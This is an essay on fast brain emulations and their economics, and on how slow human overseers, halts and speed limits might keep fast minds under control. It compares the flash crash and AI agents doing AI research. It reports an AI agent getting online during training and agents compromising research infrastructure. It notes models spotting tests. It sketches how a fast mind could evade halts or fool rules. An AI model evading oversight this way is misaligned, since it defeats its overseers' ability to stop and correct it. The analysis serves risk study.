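Events since 2014 make an overhang look more likely. The AI industry has filled large data centres with chips that almost nobody intended for emulation. If a fairly detailed model of the brain is enough, one large centre could already run a thousand emulated people at ordinary speed. Brain research has moved much more slowly, and the Oxford philosopher Saad (2025) writes that detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades. Salamon also thought that understanding how neurons compute would probably be the last obstacle. But if a faithful emulation needs a model thousands of times more demanding, computing power could still be the last obstacle.

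Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also stress computer security. If processing time is easy to steal, a project with good hackers could steal the computing power it lacked, so a small hardware overhang would offer no protection. Sandberg had earlier suggested speeding up work on scanning and brain models so that computing power would be the last requirement met. The growth of AI data centres has made that much harder.

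*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to match purpose-built AI at intellectual work. Shulman's project leads its rivals because it alone has cheap, fast researchers. If AI systems can do the same research by the time the first emulation works, those rivals will already have cheap, fast researchers of their own.

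## A market economy of emulations

Robin Hanson thought Shulman's story of a takeover by fast copies presumed a war. He sketched a rival forecast in 1994, defended it in the 2008 debate and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). It describes a world of emulations, which he calls "ems", where firms copy workers and rent them out, no single group conquers the planet, and ordinary people retire.

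The book assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That now looks unlikely, but the forecast is still the most detailed account of how fast minds might change an economy without any of them trying to seize it.

### Why no firm gets far ahead

In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that a group gains a smaller lead when its innovations leak to competitors. Humans got so far ahead of chimps, he said, because chimps could not copy what humans learnt. Other people could copy farming and, much later, factories, so the first farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads. Leads also shrink when competitors share technical standards or need each other's products.

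Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated hypertext, video calls and the first mouse to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, and then use those. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He has a point, because an emulation project mainly produces more engineers, which Engelbart's mouse did not.

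Hanson also expected the lead to pass from one team to another. The first team to make an emulation might not be the first to sell one, and the first seller might not be the first to make emulations really cheap. Regulators could take months or years to approve the product, and customers would have to reorganise their work around it.

The one-year lead that he allowed the front-runner could be large, because by his own figures the new economy eventually doubles every month, which would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. His forecast holds only because the monthly rate applies to a whole economy with chip factories, power stations and customers, which one firm does not have. In the book's *Introduction*, he suggests that growth might take about five years to climb from today's rate to the new one. A year's lead would matter little at the start of that climb but a great deal by the end, so his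 forecast depends on the secrets leaking early.

### Choosing a speed

In Hanson's economy an emulation runs at whatever speed pays. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains the cost with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. So

*cost of a subjective hour = p + m/k*

where *p* is the price of the processing and *m* is the price of storing the mind for one clock hour. At high speeds the second term almost vanishes, and an hour of thought costs about the same at a *k* of 100 as at 1,000.

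Hanson calls the speed at which an emulation's cost stops being proportional to its speed the "top cheap" speed. In *Scales*, a chapter of the book, he expects this to be a *k* of about a million, based on the speed of electronic signals. With chips like today's, heat would make the limit much lower.

Even if fast thought costs no more than slow thought, an upload may choose to run slowly because of the people it works with. Hanson wrote in 1994 that while most of an upload's colleagues are still human, being much faster "may not be worth the cost of the faster hardware".

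Suppose a task takes one subjective hour of thinking and three hours of waiting for colleagues, and the emulation rents its hardware for the whole time. The table gives the cost in units of one hour's processing at human speed.

| Speedup factor (*k*) | Colleagues at human speed | Colleagues at the same *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours, 4 units | 4 hours, 4 units |
| 10 | 3 hours 6 minutes, 31 units | 24 minutes, 4 units |
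| 1,000 | 3 hours, 3,001 units | 14 seconds, 4 units |

A fast emulation that works with humans pays 3,001 units to finish a task an hour sooner. It could pay less by pausing while it waits for them and letting someone else use the hardware, but the task would still take three hours. If its colleagues were equally fast, the extra speed would cost nothing more. Hanson therefore expected groups of emulations to settle on shared, higher speeds once they made up more of the workforce.

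By 2016 he put the typical worker's *k* at about 1,000, partly because slower workers would fall behind. At a *k* of 1,000, a century-long career takes five weeks of clock time, during which the economy little more than doubles. At a *k* of 10, the same career takes ten years and the economy doubles 120 times, so no training would stay useful throughout.

Signal delays make much higher speeds less practical. A signal moving at the speed of light covers 15 kilometres and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which at a *k* of 1,000 feels like a tenth of a second, about a human reaction time. Hanson therefore thinks emulations at this speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality if they were within 15 kilometres of each other. At a *k* of 1,000,000 the range would be 15 metres. He expects typical speeds to rise early in the era and decline later, which would make sense if cities keep getting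 wider.

Some jobs would justify paying for more speed. Managers and programmers would run faster than the people around them, because one fast mind can keep track of many connected tasks. Emulations would fall into speed classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below, and the faster classes would have higher status. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among this market's likely failures. A negotiator who can out-think the other side gains at its expense, so both sides might pay for speed that leaves neither better off.

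### Whether an economy can double every month

Most of the rapid growth in Hanson's economy comes from adding emulations. A factory today can build a machine in weeks, but the worker who operates it takes about twenty years to raise and train. Once workers are software, factories can produce labour as fast as they produce other equipment. Hanson calls it a myth that the emulations' high speed would add much to growth.

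He estimates the emulation economy's growth rate from history and from manufacturing. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster at the first change and 67 times faster at the second. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks.

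The manufacturing estimate starts from a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, a copy would need five weeks. Hanson's estimate is a month. He expects the era to last a year or two before something stranger replaces it, by which time the economy would have grown at least 4,000-fold. At a *k* of 1,000, two years is 2,000 subjective years, less than the "several millennia" he mentions. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he suggests that the innovations that end the era might already be spreading in the middle of it, which would give people outside some months to notice them.

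Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book on Econlib and called these arguments "astoundingly weak". He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to shortages of key materials, would slow growth, and that slow humans would have to do any job emulations were bad at. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's annual growth rate.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Obstacles delayed those changes but did not prevent them, and the first city to remove such obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan replied, in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, that an economy that doubles monthly must overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". Given working emulations, he put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million at most. Yudkowsky, commenting on Econlib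 (2016), asked what Caplan knew about molecular manufacturing that ruled out doubling even once a year.

One in a million is far too confident for a question nobody has tested, but the printer argument is also weak. The half of its parts that the printer cannot make includes its motors and chips, and emulations need chips most of all. A new chip factory takes years to build, so monthly doubling would require a kind of factory that does not exist. Molecular manufacturing might provide one, but then the forecast would depend on a second invention at least as hard as emulation.

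The answer also affects how fast the minds would be. If the economy doubled every eight years, a worker at a *k* of 1 would see about five doublings in a forty-year career, and would have much less reason to pay for speed to keep up. Fast minds would still have an advantage in races and negotiations, but a *k* of 1,000 might be used for specialist work instead of being the normal speed.

### Rich, slow and retired

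Wages fall quickly in Hanson's forecast because emulated minds are easy to copy. An uploaded contract lawyer who enjoys life on a low income will agree to be copied as long as each copy can earn that income. The copies compete with each other and with every other contract lawyer until pay drops to the least that any of them will accept. Hanson thinks about a thousand competing scanned people, plus a similar number of useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring nearly all wages within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware, which is too little for people with biological bodies to live on.

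Ordinary people could live on investments. They own nearly everything when the era begins, and Hanson expects their total wealth to rise very fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls. If the economy doubled every month while human wealth doubled only every five weeks, because people spent some of their returns, then after two years they would be nearly two million times richer and own 11 per cent of the total.

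Pensioners would also be unusually patient, because a month's wait for money to double would feel like a month to them but like 83 years to a typical emulation. Hanson noted in 1994 that if interest rates rose to match the speed of fast uploads, slower people would be much more tempted to save.

Some people could fare much worse than the average. If people need 100 dollars a day, prices hold steady, and savings grow as fast as the economy, someone who starts with 10,000 dollars has about 23 million after a year. Someone with about 4,400 dollars earns just enough to cover expenses, and someone with 2,000 dollars runs out of money after 27 days. Government payments would have to be ready before then to keep that person solvent. Hanson advised owning a broad mix of assets before the change and not depending on wages, but this is little use to people who have only their wages. In 1994 he thought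 governments could tax uploads and their copies to compensate the losers, though he admitted that politicians often fail to make such deals.

The 23 million might also buy less than it seems to. When readers on Econlib asked what emulations would produce, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what they need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. People would be immensely rich, but their wealth would be in shares of server farms. If the farms' operators bid for the same land and electricity as everyone else, the price of a house or a field could rise too.

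### More than a week

Yudkowsky had this forecast in mind when he doubted that emulations would let people trade them as property for "more than a week of bio time".

Hanson replied that he had not assumed slavery and preferred free emulations who rent their hardware. He asked whether Yudkowsky could not imagine great inequality "without the poor multitudes immediately exterminating the rich few", or whether he expected extermination only when the poor think faster than the rich. Self-interest normally restrains both sides. In 1994 Hanson had asked why short people do not rise up tonight and kill the tall, and answered that they know blond people might be next and that some of their best friends are tall.

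Shulman replied that most genocides of the past hundred years involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority. This history shows that wealth alone is poor protection, though it doesn't mean a massacre is likely in any given year, since most rich minorities live in peace.

Hanson's better argument is that fast workers who expect to retire to slow speeds have reason to protect the property of slow retirees. Emulations whose minds have grown too inflexible to compete can retire cheaply by running at a very low speed. If humans hold their wealth through the same banks and courts, robbing humans weakens everyone's property claims.

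The weak point is whether humans and emulations would stay mixed. In 1994 Hanson warned that violence is more common between groups separated by place and culture, and he recommended letting uploads live and work among ordinary people. In the book, humans live far from the emulations' cities, and emulations at different speeds have different cultures. He still recommends mixing human and emulation institutions, but he forecasts roughly the kind of separation he had thought dangerous. The law could also easily distinguish a retired emulation from a human.

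Caplan turned the speed of emulations into a calculation. If each generation of them has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he wrote, the chance over one human year is around 40 per cent. The formula is

*chance = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of generations. His figure needs about 100 generations a year, which at a *k* of 1,000 means one every ten subjective years. With a generation of 25 years the chance is 18 per cent, and with a century-long working life it is 5 per cent.

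The calculation also assumes that the risk builds up in subjective time. Some of it would, because conspirators need time to think and to persuade each other. But 25 subjective years pass in nine days, and human owners will hardly have done anything new in that time to provoke a revolt. An emulation whose job and laws have not changed may be as content at the end as at the beginning.

Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen to people after the era ended. He did not dispute the arithmetic. Caplan asked again whether his argument was wrong, and if so why. Hanson's next reply, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, dealt with other disagreements. Caplan himself does not expect the revolt, because he thinks owners would copy only the most docile workers and keep them as slaves. Hanson finds this implausible because the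 most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

### Stolen computers

Property would be secure only if computers were secure. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that if processing time is easy to steal, the arrival of emulations is more likely to upset the balance of power between states. Emulations need processing time to exist, so a group that stole a data centre could use it to run an army of them.

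Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on whether the machines that run emulations can be kept secure. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if they can, and may make it more dangerous if they cannot. They lean towards thinking openness is safer, and tentatively recommend open research and open-source software. This fits Hanson's forecast, because publishing methods, like leaking them, keeps any leader from getting far ahead. But if computers are insecure, publication would also give the methods to anyone who could break into one.

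A safe market in emulations requires designs to be shared freely and every individual mind to be guarded. Hanson warned that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, millions of copies might be tortured into slavery.

He thinks well-designed computers can do this, and points to operating systems whose core has been proved secure and to systems that limit the powers of each part. Caplan disagreed. A proof covers only the part it describes, and does not stop an employee from letting an attacker in. Delay is also more dangerous when attackers are fast. If human staff take a week to install a fix, an attacker at a *k* of 1,000 has 19 subjective years to exploit the flaw. Emulated guards could keep up, but people would then depend on them for protection from other fast minds.

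### Losing control without a takeover

Caplan finds the market forecast comforting. He wrote that people would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and that robots would dominate them no more than workers dominate shareholders. Hanson replied in the comments by asking him to consider how much control shareholders have over public companies today.

Shareholders would have even less control in a fast economy. Between one annual meeting and the next, the company's managers would experience 1,000 subjective years, enough for ten century-long careers in succession. A shareholder could hire a fast agent to watch the managers, but if she spoke to him once a month, he would work for 83 years between conversations. She might own the company throughout and receive honest reports and excellent returns without ever making a decision that mattered.

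Governments would have the same trouble. A parliament that sets a budget once a year would find the economy 4,096 times larger by the next budget. Elections would be difficult too. Equal votes for emulations would reward whoever made the most copies before an election, so Hanson suggests that votes weighted by speed might work better. With ten billion emulations at a *k* of 1,000, eight billion humans would then hold less than a tenth of one per cent of the vote. Humans could deny emulations the vote altogether, but Hanson had warned against that kind of separation.

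Humans could lose their wealth even through ordinary legislation, without anyone hating them. Shulman pointed out that if a government redistributed income equally, as many partly do today, each human's share would be too small to live on, because an emulation can live on much less than a human.

Nobody would need to plan this. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who fears "multipolar traps", in which competitors each give up something they value because those who keep it fall behind. For instance, a city could make every change to property rights wait one clock month, so that people had time to object. Emulations would experience that month as 83 years, so a city without such a law would attract their business. In an economy that doubles monthly, it would soon be much larger than the city with the law.

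People could lose control of events without a takeover, and on Hanson's figures they probably would within a year or two. Copying would be the main cause, even at human speed (*k* = 1), because emulations would outnumber people and eliminate their wages. High speed would take away the time voters and owners usually have to respond. This outcome is milder than a runaway AGI in one respect, since the minds in charge would have human motives and might feel some gratitude to the people they came from. But it is harder to resist, because there is no single system to switch off and everyone outside would depend on the emulation economy for their pensions. If Caplan is right about the bottlenecks, people would have decades to write the rules, and many emulations would have little reason to run fast.

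## Trading machines faster than the people who oversee them

Regulators already oversee stock markets in which programs trade far faster than any person can follow. According to Sandberg's 2018 paper on fast computing, the delays in automated trading shrank from seconds at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. These programs are much simpler than emulated minds, but they are the best real example of fast agents overseen by slower people.

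### Fast computers, slow levers

The outside world, which looks dim to a fast sensor, is also "sluggish" to a fast controller. A robot arm takes just as long to move however quickly a computer decides to move it. Adapted to subjective time, Sandberg's formula for the wait is

*subjective wait = k × L × (2/v + K)*

where *L* is the length of the moving part, *v* is the speed of signals along it, and *K* is its sluggishness in seconds per metre. (Sandberg counts the wait in processor cycles, and his printed formula divides by the processor's frequency where it should multiply.) An arm one metre long with a *K* of 0.1 responds in a tenth of a second, which feels like 28 hours at a *k* of 1,000,000. Speed is therefore worth most where both the news and the levers are electronic, as they are on a stock exchange.

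Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for the difference between the speed of a process and the speed of its control. A helmsman who reacts late to a boat's drift oversteers and makes it swing from side to side. If a problem feeds on itself, the delay matters even more:

*growth before anyone acts = 2^(k × delay / doubling time)*

A modest increase in the speed of emulations can make good oversight useless. For example, if a quarrel among emulations doubles in size every subjective day and their overseers take one clock hour to react, the quarrel grows by 3 per cent before they act when the emulations run at human speed (*k* = 1). At a *k* of 10 it grows by a third, and at 100 it grows eighteenfold. At 1,000 there is time for more than 41 doublings, so the quarrel will be over before the overseers act.

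He also describes an "ethical gap" between the speed of computers and the time people need to decide what the computers should do. Faster controls do little to close it. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Moscow and Washington, long enough for a telephone call, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in about five minutes and recovered most of that loss within half an hour. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares.

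Investors were already nervous that day about Greek debt and a British election. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

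High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts. From 2:41 they were selling heavily too. With few other buyers left, their programs passed the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told a Senate committee that the Dow Jones index was down 3.9 per cent at 2:42 and lost another 573 points, or 5.5 per cent, in the next five minutes.

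At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not complete any. The rule is meant to keep falling prices from setting off standing sell orders that push prices down further. Some buyers returned, and after trading resumed at 2:45:33 prices steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

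Many individual shares fared worse. Trading firms' systems had halted automatically so that staff could check what was happening, which left very few buyers. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60 per cent above or below those of moments earlier. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later agreed to cancel those trades.

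In a survey the next month, more than 80 per cent of US financial advisers blamed the crash on reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded the same way during it as on the previous three days. Much of the damage came from the fund's crude instruction to sell without regard to price or time. When its staff had taken both into account on an earlier occasion, selling the same number of contracts took more than five hours.

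Investigators were slower still. In 2015, five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, to make others expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty the following year, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. For an emulated mind running at a *k* of 1,000, those five years would last 5,000 subjective years.

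### Crashes that nobody sees

People could watch the flash crash as it happened. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for price swings too brief for people to watch. They searched price records from several exchanges between 2006 and 2011. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about a dozen per trading day, including a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds.

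Johnson and colleagues compared the durations of these crashes and spikes with human limits. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice something and act on it. The sizes of events lasting a second or more fitted a power law, in which larger events are rarer in a regular proportion. Power laws also describe price movements over longer periods. The fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They concluded that people and programs set prices together above these thresholds, while programs alone set them below.

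Their model also offers a reason why a market of machines might jump about. Each of *N* traders watches the last *m* price movements and picks from a pool of 2^(m+1) different strategies. The ratio that matters is

*η = 2^(m+1) / N*

If η is above 1, there are more strategies than traders and few traders act together by accident, but if it is below 1, traders crowd into the same strategies and buy or sell as a group. Programs that have to act within milliseconds must be simple, so their *m* is small. With an *m* of 3 there are only 16 strategies, so a thousand programs would average more than 60 per strategy. Having a hundred times as many traders makes typical price swings a hundred times larger in a crowded market, but only about ten times larger in an uncrowded one.

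The match with human reaction times is suggestive, but the price records do not show who placed each order. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that choosing between them might require knowing who the traders were. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares such events in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, describes their causes as disputed. One rival explanation is a single large order. If someone sends an order to sell 50,000 shares at once, and buyers want only a few thousand at each price, the order uses up the buyers at one price after another, and the price can tick down ten times within milliseconds without any other program reacting.

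Johnson and colleagues suggest a link with the 2008 financial crisis, but the evidence for it is weaker. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial companies, though many slower-moving causes made bank shares unusually volatile in those years.

Whichever explanation is right, nobody can step in during an event that lasts 25 milliseconds. The crowding model applies less directly to emulations, however, because they could think fast without thinking simply. At a *k* of 1,000,000, an emulated trader would have a week to think in the time a grandmaster takes to see checkmate. Copies of one trader might still crowd together, because a thousand of them reading the same news might all decide to sell.

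### Rules made in advance

The trading programs acted faster than their overseers but did not take over from them. They had narrow aims, and none tried to disable the five-second pause or stop the exchanges from cancelling trades. The pause worked because people had chosen it long before they needed it. Sandberg uses "cached" for responses like this, which people plan beforehand and can start at once.

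The exchanges could also undo much of the harm afterwards, because trades are entries in records they control. People could not recall a stolen secret or an engineered virus that way.

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a further rule that the SEC approved in June 2010. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. But an automatic halt responds only to what its designers thought to measure. A fall of 1 per cent in 25 milliseconds, for example, would not have triggered the new rule. Sandberg warns that such halts can create a false sense of security. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

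An emulated trader could study such a rule and sell just slowly enough to avoid triggering it. Human traders can do this too, but at a *k* of 1,000 the emulation would have three and a half days to plan within each five-minute window. Like most people, it would also care whether it was switched off, which the trading programs did not. This makes emulations more like the runaway AGI that people fear, which might resist being stopped because it could then no longer reach its goal.

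### How long a halt takes

The table shows how long some real reactions and halts would last for a fast mind.

| Reaction or halt | Clock time | At *k* = 1,000 | At *k* = 10,000 | At *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing something and acting | 1 second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| The futures exchange's pause | 5 seconds | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| OpenAI's halt, once ordered | 35 seconds | 10 hours | 4 days | 1.1 years |
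| The SEC's trading halt | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 9.5 years |
| Stopping an AI agent by hand | 2.5 hours | 15 weeks | 2.9 years | 285 years |

The last row comes from an incident in September 2026. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. Monitoring software raised an alert within minutes, and a staff member soon acknowledged it. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

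On 18 November OpenAI set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to its *Control Room*, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. Output also stops if the central system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

In those 35 seconds, a fast mind could not do everything a person could do in four days or a year. It would not have time to copy itself elsewhere over the network, for instance. But it could spend days of its own time wording instructions to an accomplice, then send them in well under a second. A halt is therefore much safer if the mind's only way out is a narrow channel that someone checks.

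### Speed limits

Overseers could also slow the mind down. Sandberg suggests that governments could mandate speed limits for computers, citing deliberate delays on stock markets as an example. IEX, a US exchange, already sends incoming orders through 61 kilometres of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay prevents some fast traders from exploiting slower ones, but it is far too short for a person to step in. Stan reports that a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down.

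None of these proposals was written for emulations, but the idea would suit them well, because slowing an emulation down does not hurt it or make it any less clever. A regulator could set the limit with a simple rule:

*largest k = subjective time allowed before a halt / overseers' delay*

Suppose the regulator will tolerate eight subjective hours between a problem and a halt. If the response takes 35 seconds, *k* can be at most about 820. The limit falls to 32 if the response takes 15 minutes and to about 3 if it takes 2.5 hours. Firms that wanted to run faster minds would then have a reason to pay for faster oversight.

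The speed limit would be hard to check from outside. Electricity use would not show whether a firm was running a few fast emulations or many slow ones, so inspectors would need access to the computers themselves. A firm could also obey the limit but run more copies, which would leave the large research workforce Shulman describes mostly intact.

An alternative is to let the minds think at any speed but limit how often they can act, much as exchanges limit how many messages a trading firm may send. If an emulation at a *k* of 10,000 could send one message per clock minute, people outside would have a minute to read each message, while the emulation would have a week to write it. The limit would give people time to respond, but the emulation would keep its advantage in planning.

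Competition would put pressure on either kind of limit. Sandberg cites estimates that a one-millisecond lead in trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable laid to save five milliseconds. Emulation firms in races and negotiations would be similarly tempted to gain speed. Pressure for speed can weaken human control even without a race for profit. A drone pilot, for example, is the slowest part of the system and gets blamed when the system performs badly, but needs time to decide responsibly.

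Firms can also resist the rules themselves. In 2015 and 2016 the CFTC proposed compulsory risk controls for automated trading, registration for some traders, and access to their source code without a subpoena. According to a summary of the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), it dropped the proposals after strong opposition from the industry. Voluntary restraint is no easier to maintain. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI slowed some of its work in 2026, while its rival Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. That dispute was about how fast to develop AI, but a firm deciding whether to slow its emulations would face much the same choice.

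The SEC's trading halts avoided part of this problem because they applied to every US exchange at once, so none could win business by ignoring them. A speed limit for emulations would need to cover every country with enough computers to run them, or the fastest minds would work elsewhere.

If governments could not agree on a limit, they might appoint emulated overseers who run as fast as the minds they watch. Sandberg points out that empires handled a similar problem by letting distant governors act without waiting for orders, since a province could otherwise rebel and fortify itself before an army arrived. But governors sometimes rebelled too, and a fast overseer, like a shareholder's fast agent, could experience decades between reports.

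## AI that does AI research, compared with fast emulations

Governments have no emulations to oversee yet, but AI companies already use fast software to help design later AI systems. The fear of a runaway AGI starts from this feedback loop. Unlike the argument about fast emulations, it also involves minds more capable than people, with motives that no human has ever had.

### The runaway argument

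In 2022 Andrew Critch, who researches the risks of AI, recommended slow-motion videos to show people how they might look to a fast AI. He wrote that anyone who pictures a year going well for humanity should also picture AI all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people, for ten million subjective years. A reader asked whether actions would speed up as much as decisions. Motors are hard to control below a certain time-scale, and at that speed light would take more than a subjective week to reach the far side of the Earth.

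Critch's picture would fit fast emulations just as well. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lay out the full case about AGI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

1. Companies make an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, so nobody knows in detail how it works.
2. Training on long, hard tasks produces systems that pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones the company wanted, because training rewards what a system does and not why it does it.
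4. AI becomes better than people at research, including AI research, and goes on to become far more capable.
5. A system like this could get more of what it wants by taking the Earth's energy and matter for itself, and people would not survive that.

The book illustrates the argument with a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its company's control, finds money and helpers online, and eventually releases an engineered disease. Speed helps Sable, but a slow machine far better than people at science and persuasion would be dangerous for the same reasons. Fast emulations would have to get their whole advantage from having more time to think and more copies of themselves.

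The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. If training can give an AI good enough motives, its power matters much less. People also have time to notice and correct bad motives if AI research does not speed itself up.

### Point by point

| | Fast emulation | AI that does AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Source of speed | Faster computers, or a simpler model of the brain | Faster computers, smaller models, or methods that need fewer steps |
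| Copying | Easy once someone has scanned a brain | Easy once a company has trained the model |
| Ease of redesign | Hard, because evolution made the design and engineers may not understand it | Easier, because engineers can change the training and repeat it |
| Motives | At first, those of the scanned person | Whatever the training produced |
| Need for the outside world | Electricity, hardware, news and probably company | Electricity, hardware, and data or experiments |

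A thousand copies of an emulated engineer would each learn different things and could share them only by talking or writing, as people do. But a company can record the work of a thousand copies of an AI and train the next version on all of it.

Redesign makes a bigger difference. In 2008 Yudkowsky described emulations as "more of the same", since they are people running faster, but he expected that the engineers who made them a thousand times cheaper would also upgrade them. The result would be an AI that started from a human brain.

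AI engineers can change a model without understanding it, by altering its data, size or training method and retraining it. The largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post. Waiting for these runs slows the loop in which AI does AI research, much as waiting for chip factories slows a speed explosion.

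Better methods can shorten the wait, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. On the same chips, a run that took a hundred days at the start would take less than three and a half hours at the end. Companies have mostly used these savings to train more capable models, so their biggest runs still take months.

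### Whether human motives are safer

Some people want emulations because emulated minds would have human motives. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion among researchers, raises the possibility that an upload's motives would be more reliably good than a language model's. Employers, voters and courts have long experience of judging whom to trust, and a project could scan someone with a good record. Nearly everyone also wants other people to go on living, which rules out much of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

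But all this experience comes from people who lived for a hundred years at most, among others about as powerful as themselves. At a *k* of 1,000, an emulation would experience more years than any of them in a little over five weeks. Nobody has seen how a human character develops after that long. The emulation might grow wiser, or lose interest in the concerns of people it last spoke to a subjective lifetime ago.

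Power makes the prediction even harder. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and he eventually dies. An emulation that commands loyal copies of itself has neither restraint. Choosing a good person to scan would help, but whoever runs the project makes that choice, and a government that wants to rule the world will look for someone loyal to it.

Faults in the copy could also change its motives. Where engineers cannot measure part of the brain, they may train an artificial neural network to fill the gap. Opponents of emulation research imagine a copy that behaves just like the original person for thirty seconds but learns in a way no human does, and so slowly becomes someone else. A short interview would not reveal this. A tester could run the copy for ten subjective years, which takes under four days at a *k* of 1,000, but people change a lot in ten years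 anyway. If the scan destroyed the original, the tester would have nobody to compare the copy with.

Companies cannot choose an AI's motives by choosing a person to emulate. They reward good behaviour and hope it comes from good motives, but tests of those motives are becoming less reliable. In a short research update from November 2026, published in the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Girit, Hariharan and Shor report that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their motives from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looks fake. An emulated person might also see through a clumsy test, but the testers would at least know what sort of thing a person might hide.

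An AI also has no inherited fear of death, and no ambition or resentment unless training produces something like them. This may be an advantage over a human mind, but it does not make an AI safe, because a system whose only goal is to finish its task may try to get around a security barrier that blocks it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with many more restrictions.

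Human motives therefore make it less likely that everyone dies, but they do little to prevent tyranny. They also protect people best at the start, when the copies have lived for only a few subjective years and still depend on others.

### How fast AI works now

The speedup factor measures experience, and nobody knows whether an AI has any. An AI's writing speed, however, is easy to compare with a person's. People speak about 150 words a minute and type about 40. Language models write in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and in 2025 large models typically wrote 50 to 200 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute, 30 times as fast as speech and more than 110 times as fast as typing. Some companies run models on specialized chips at around 2,000 tokens a second, or 600 times as fast as speech.

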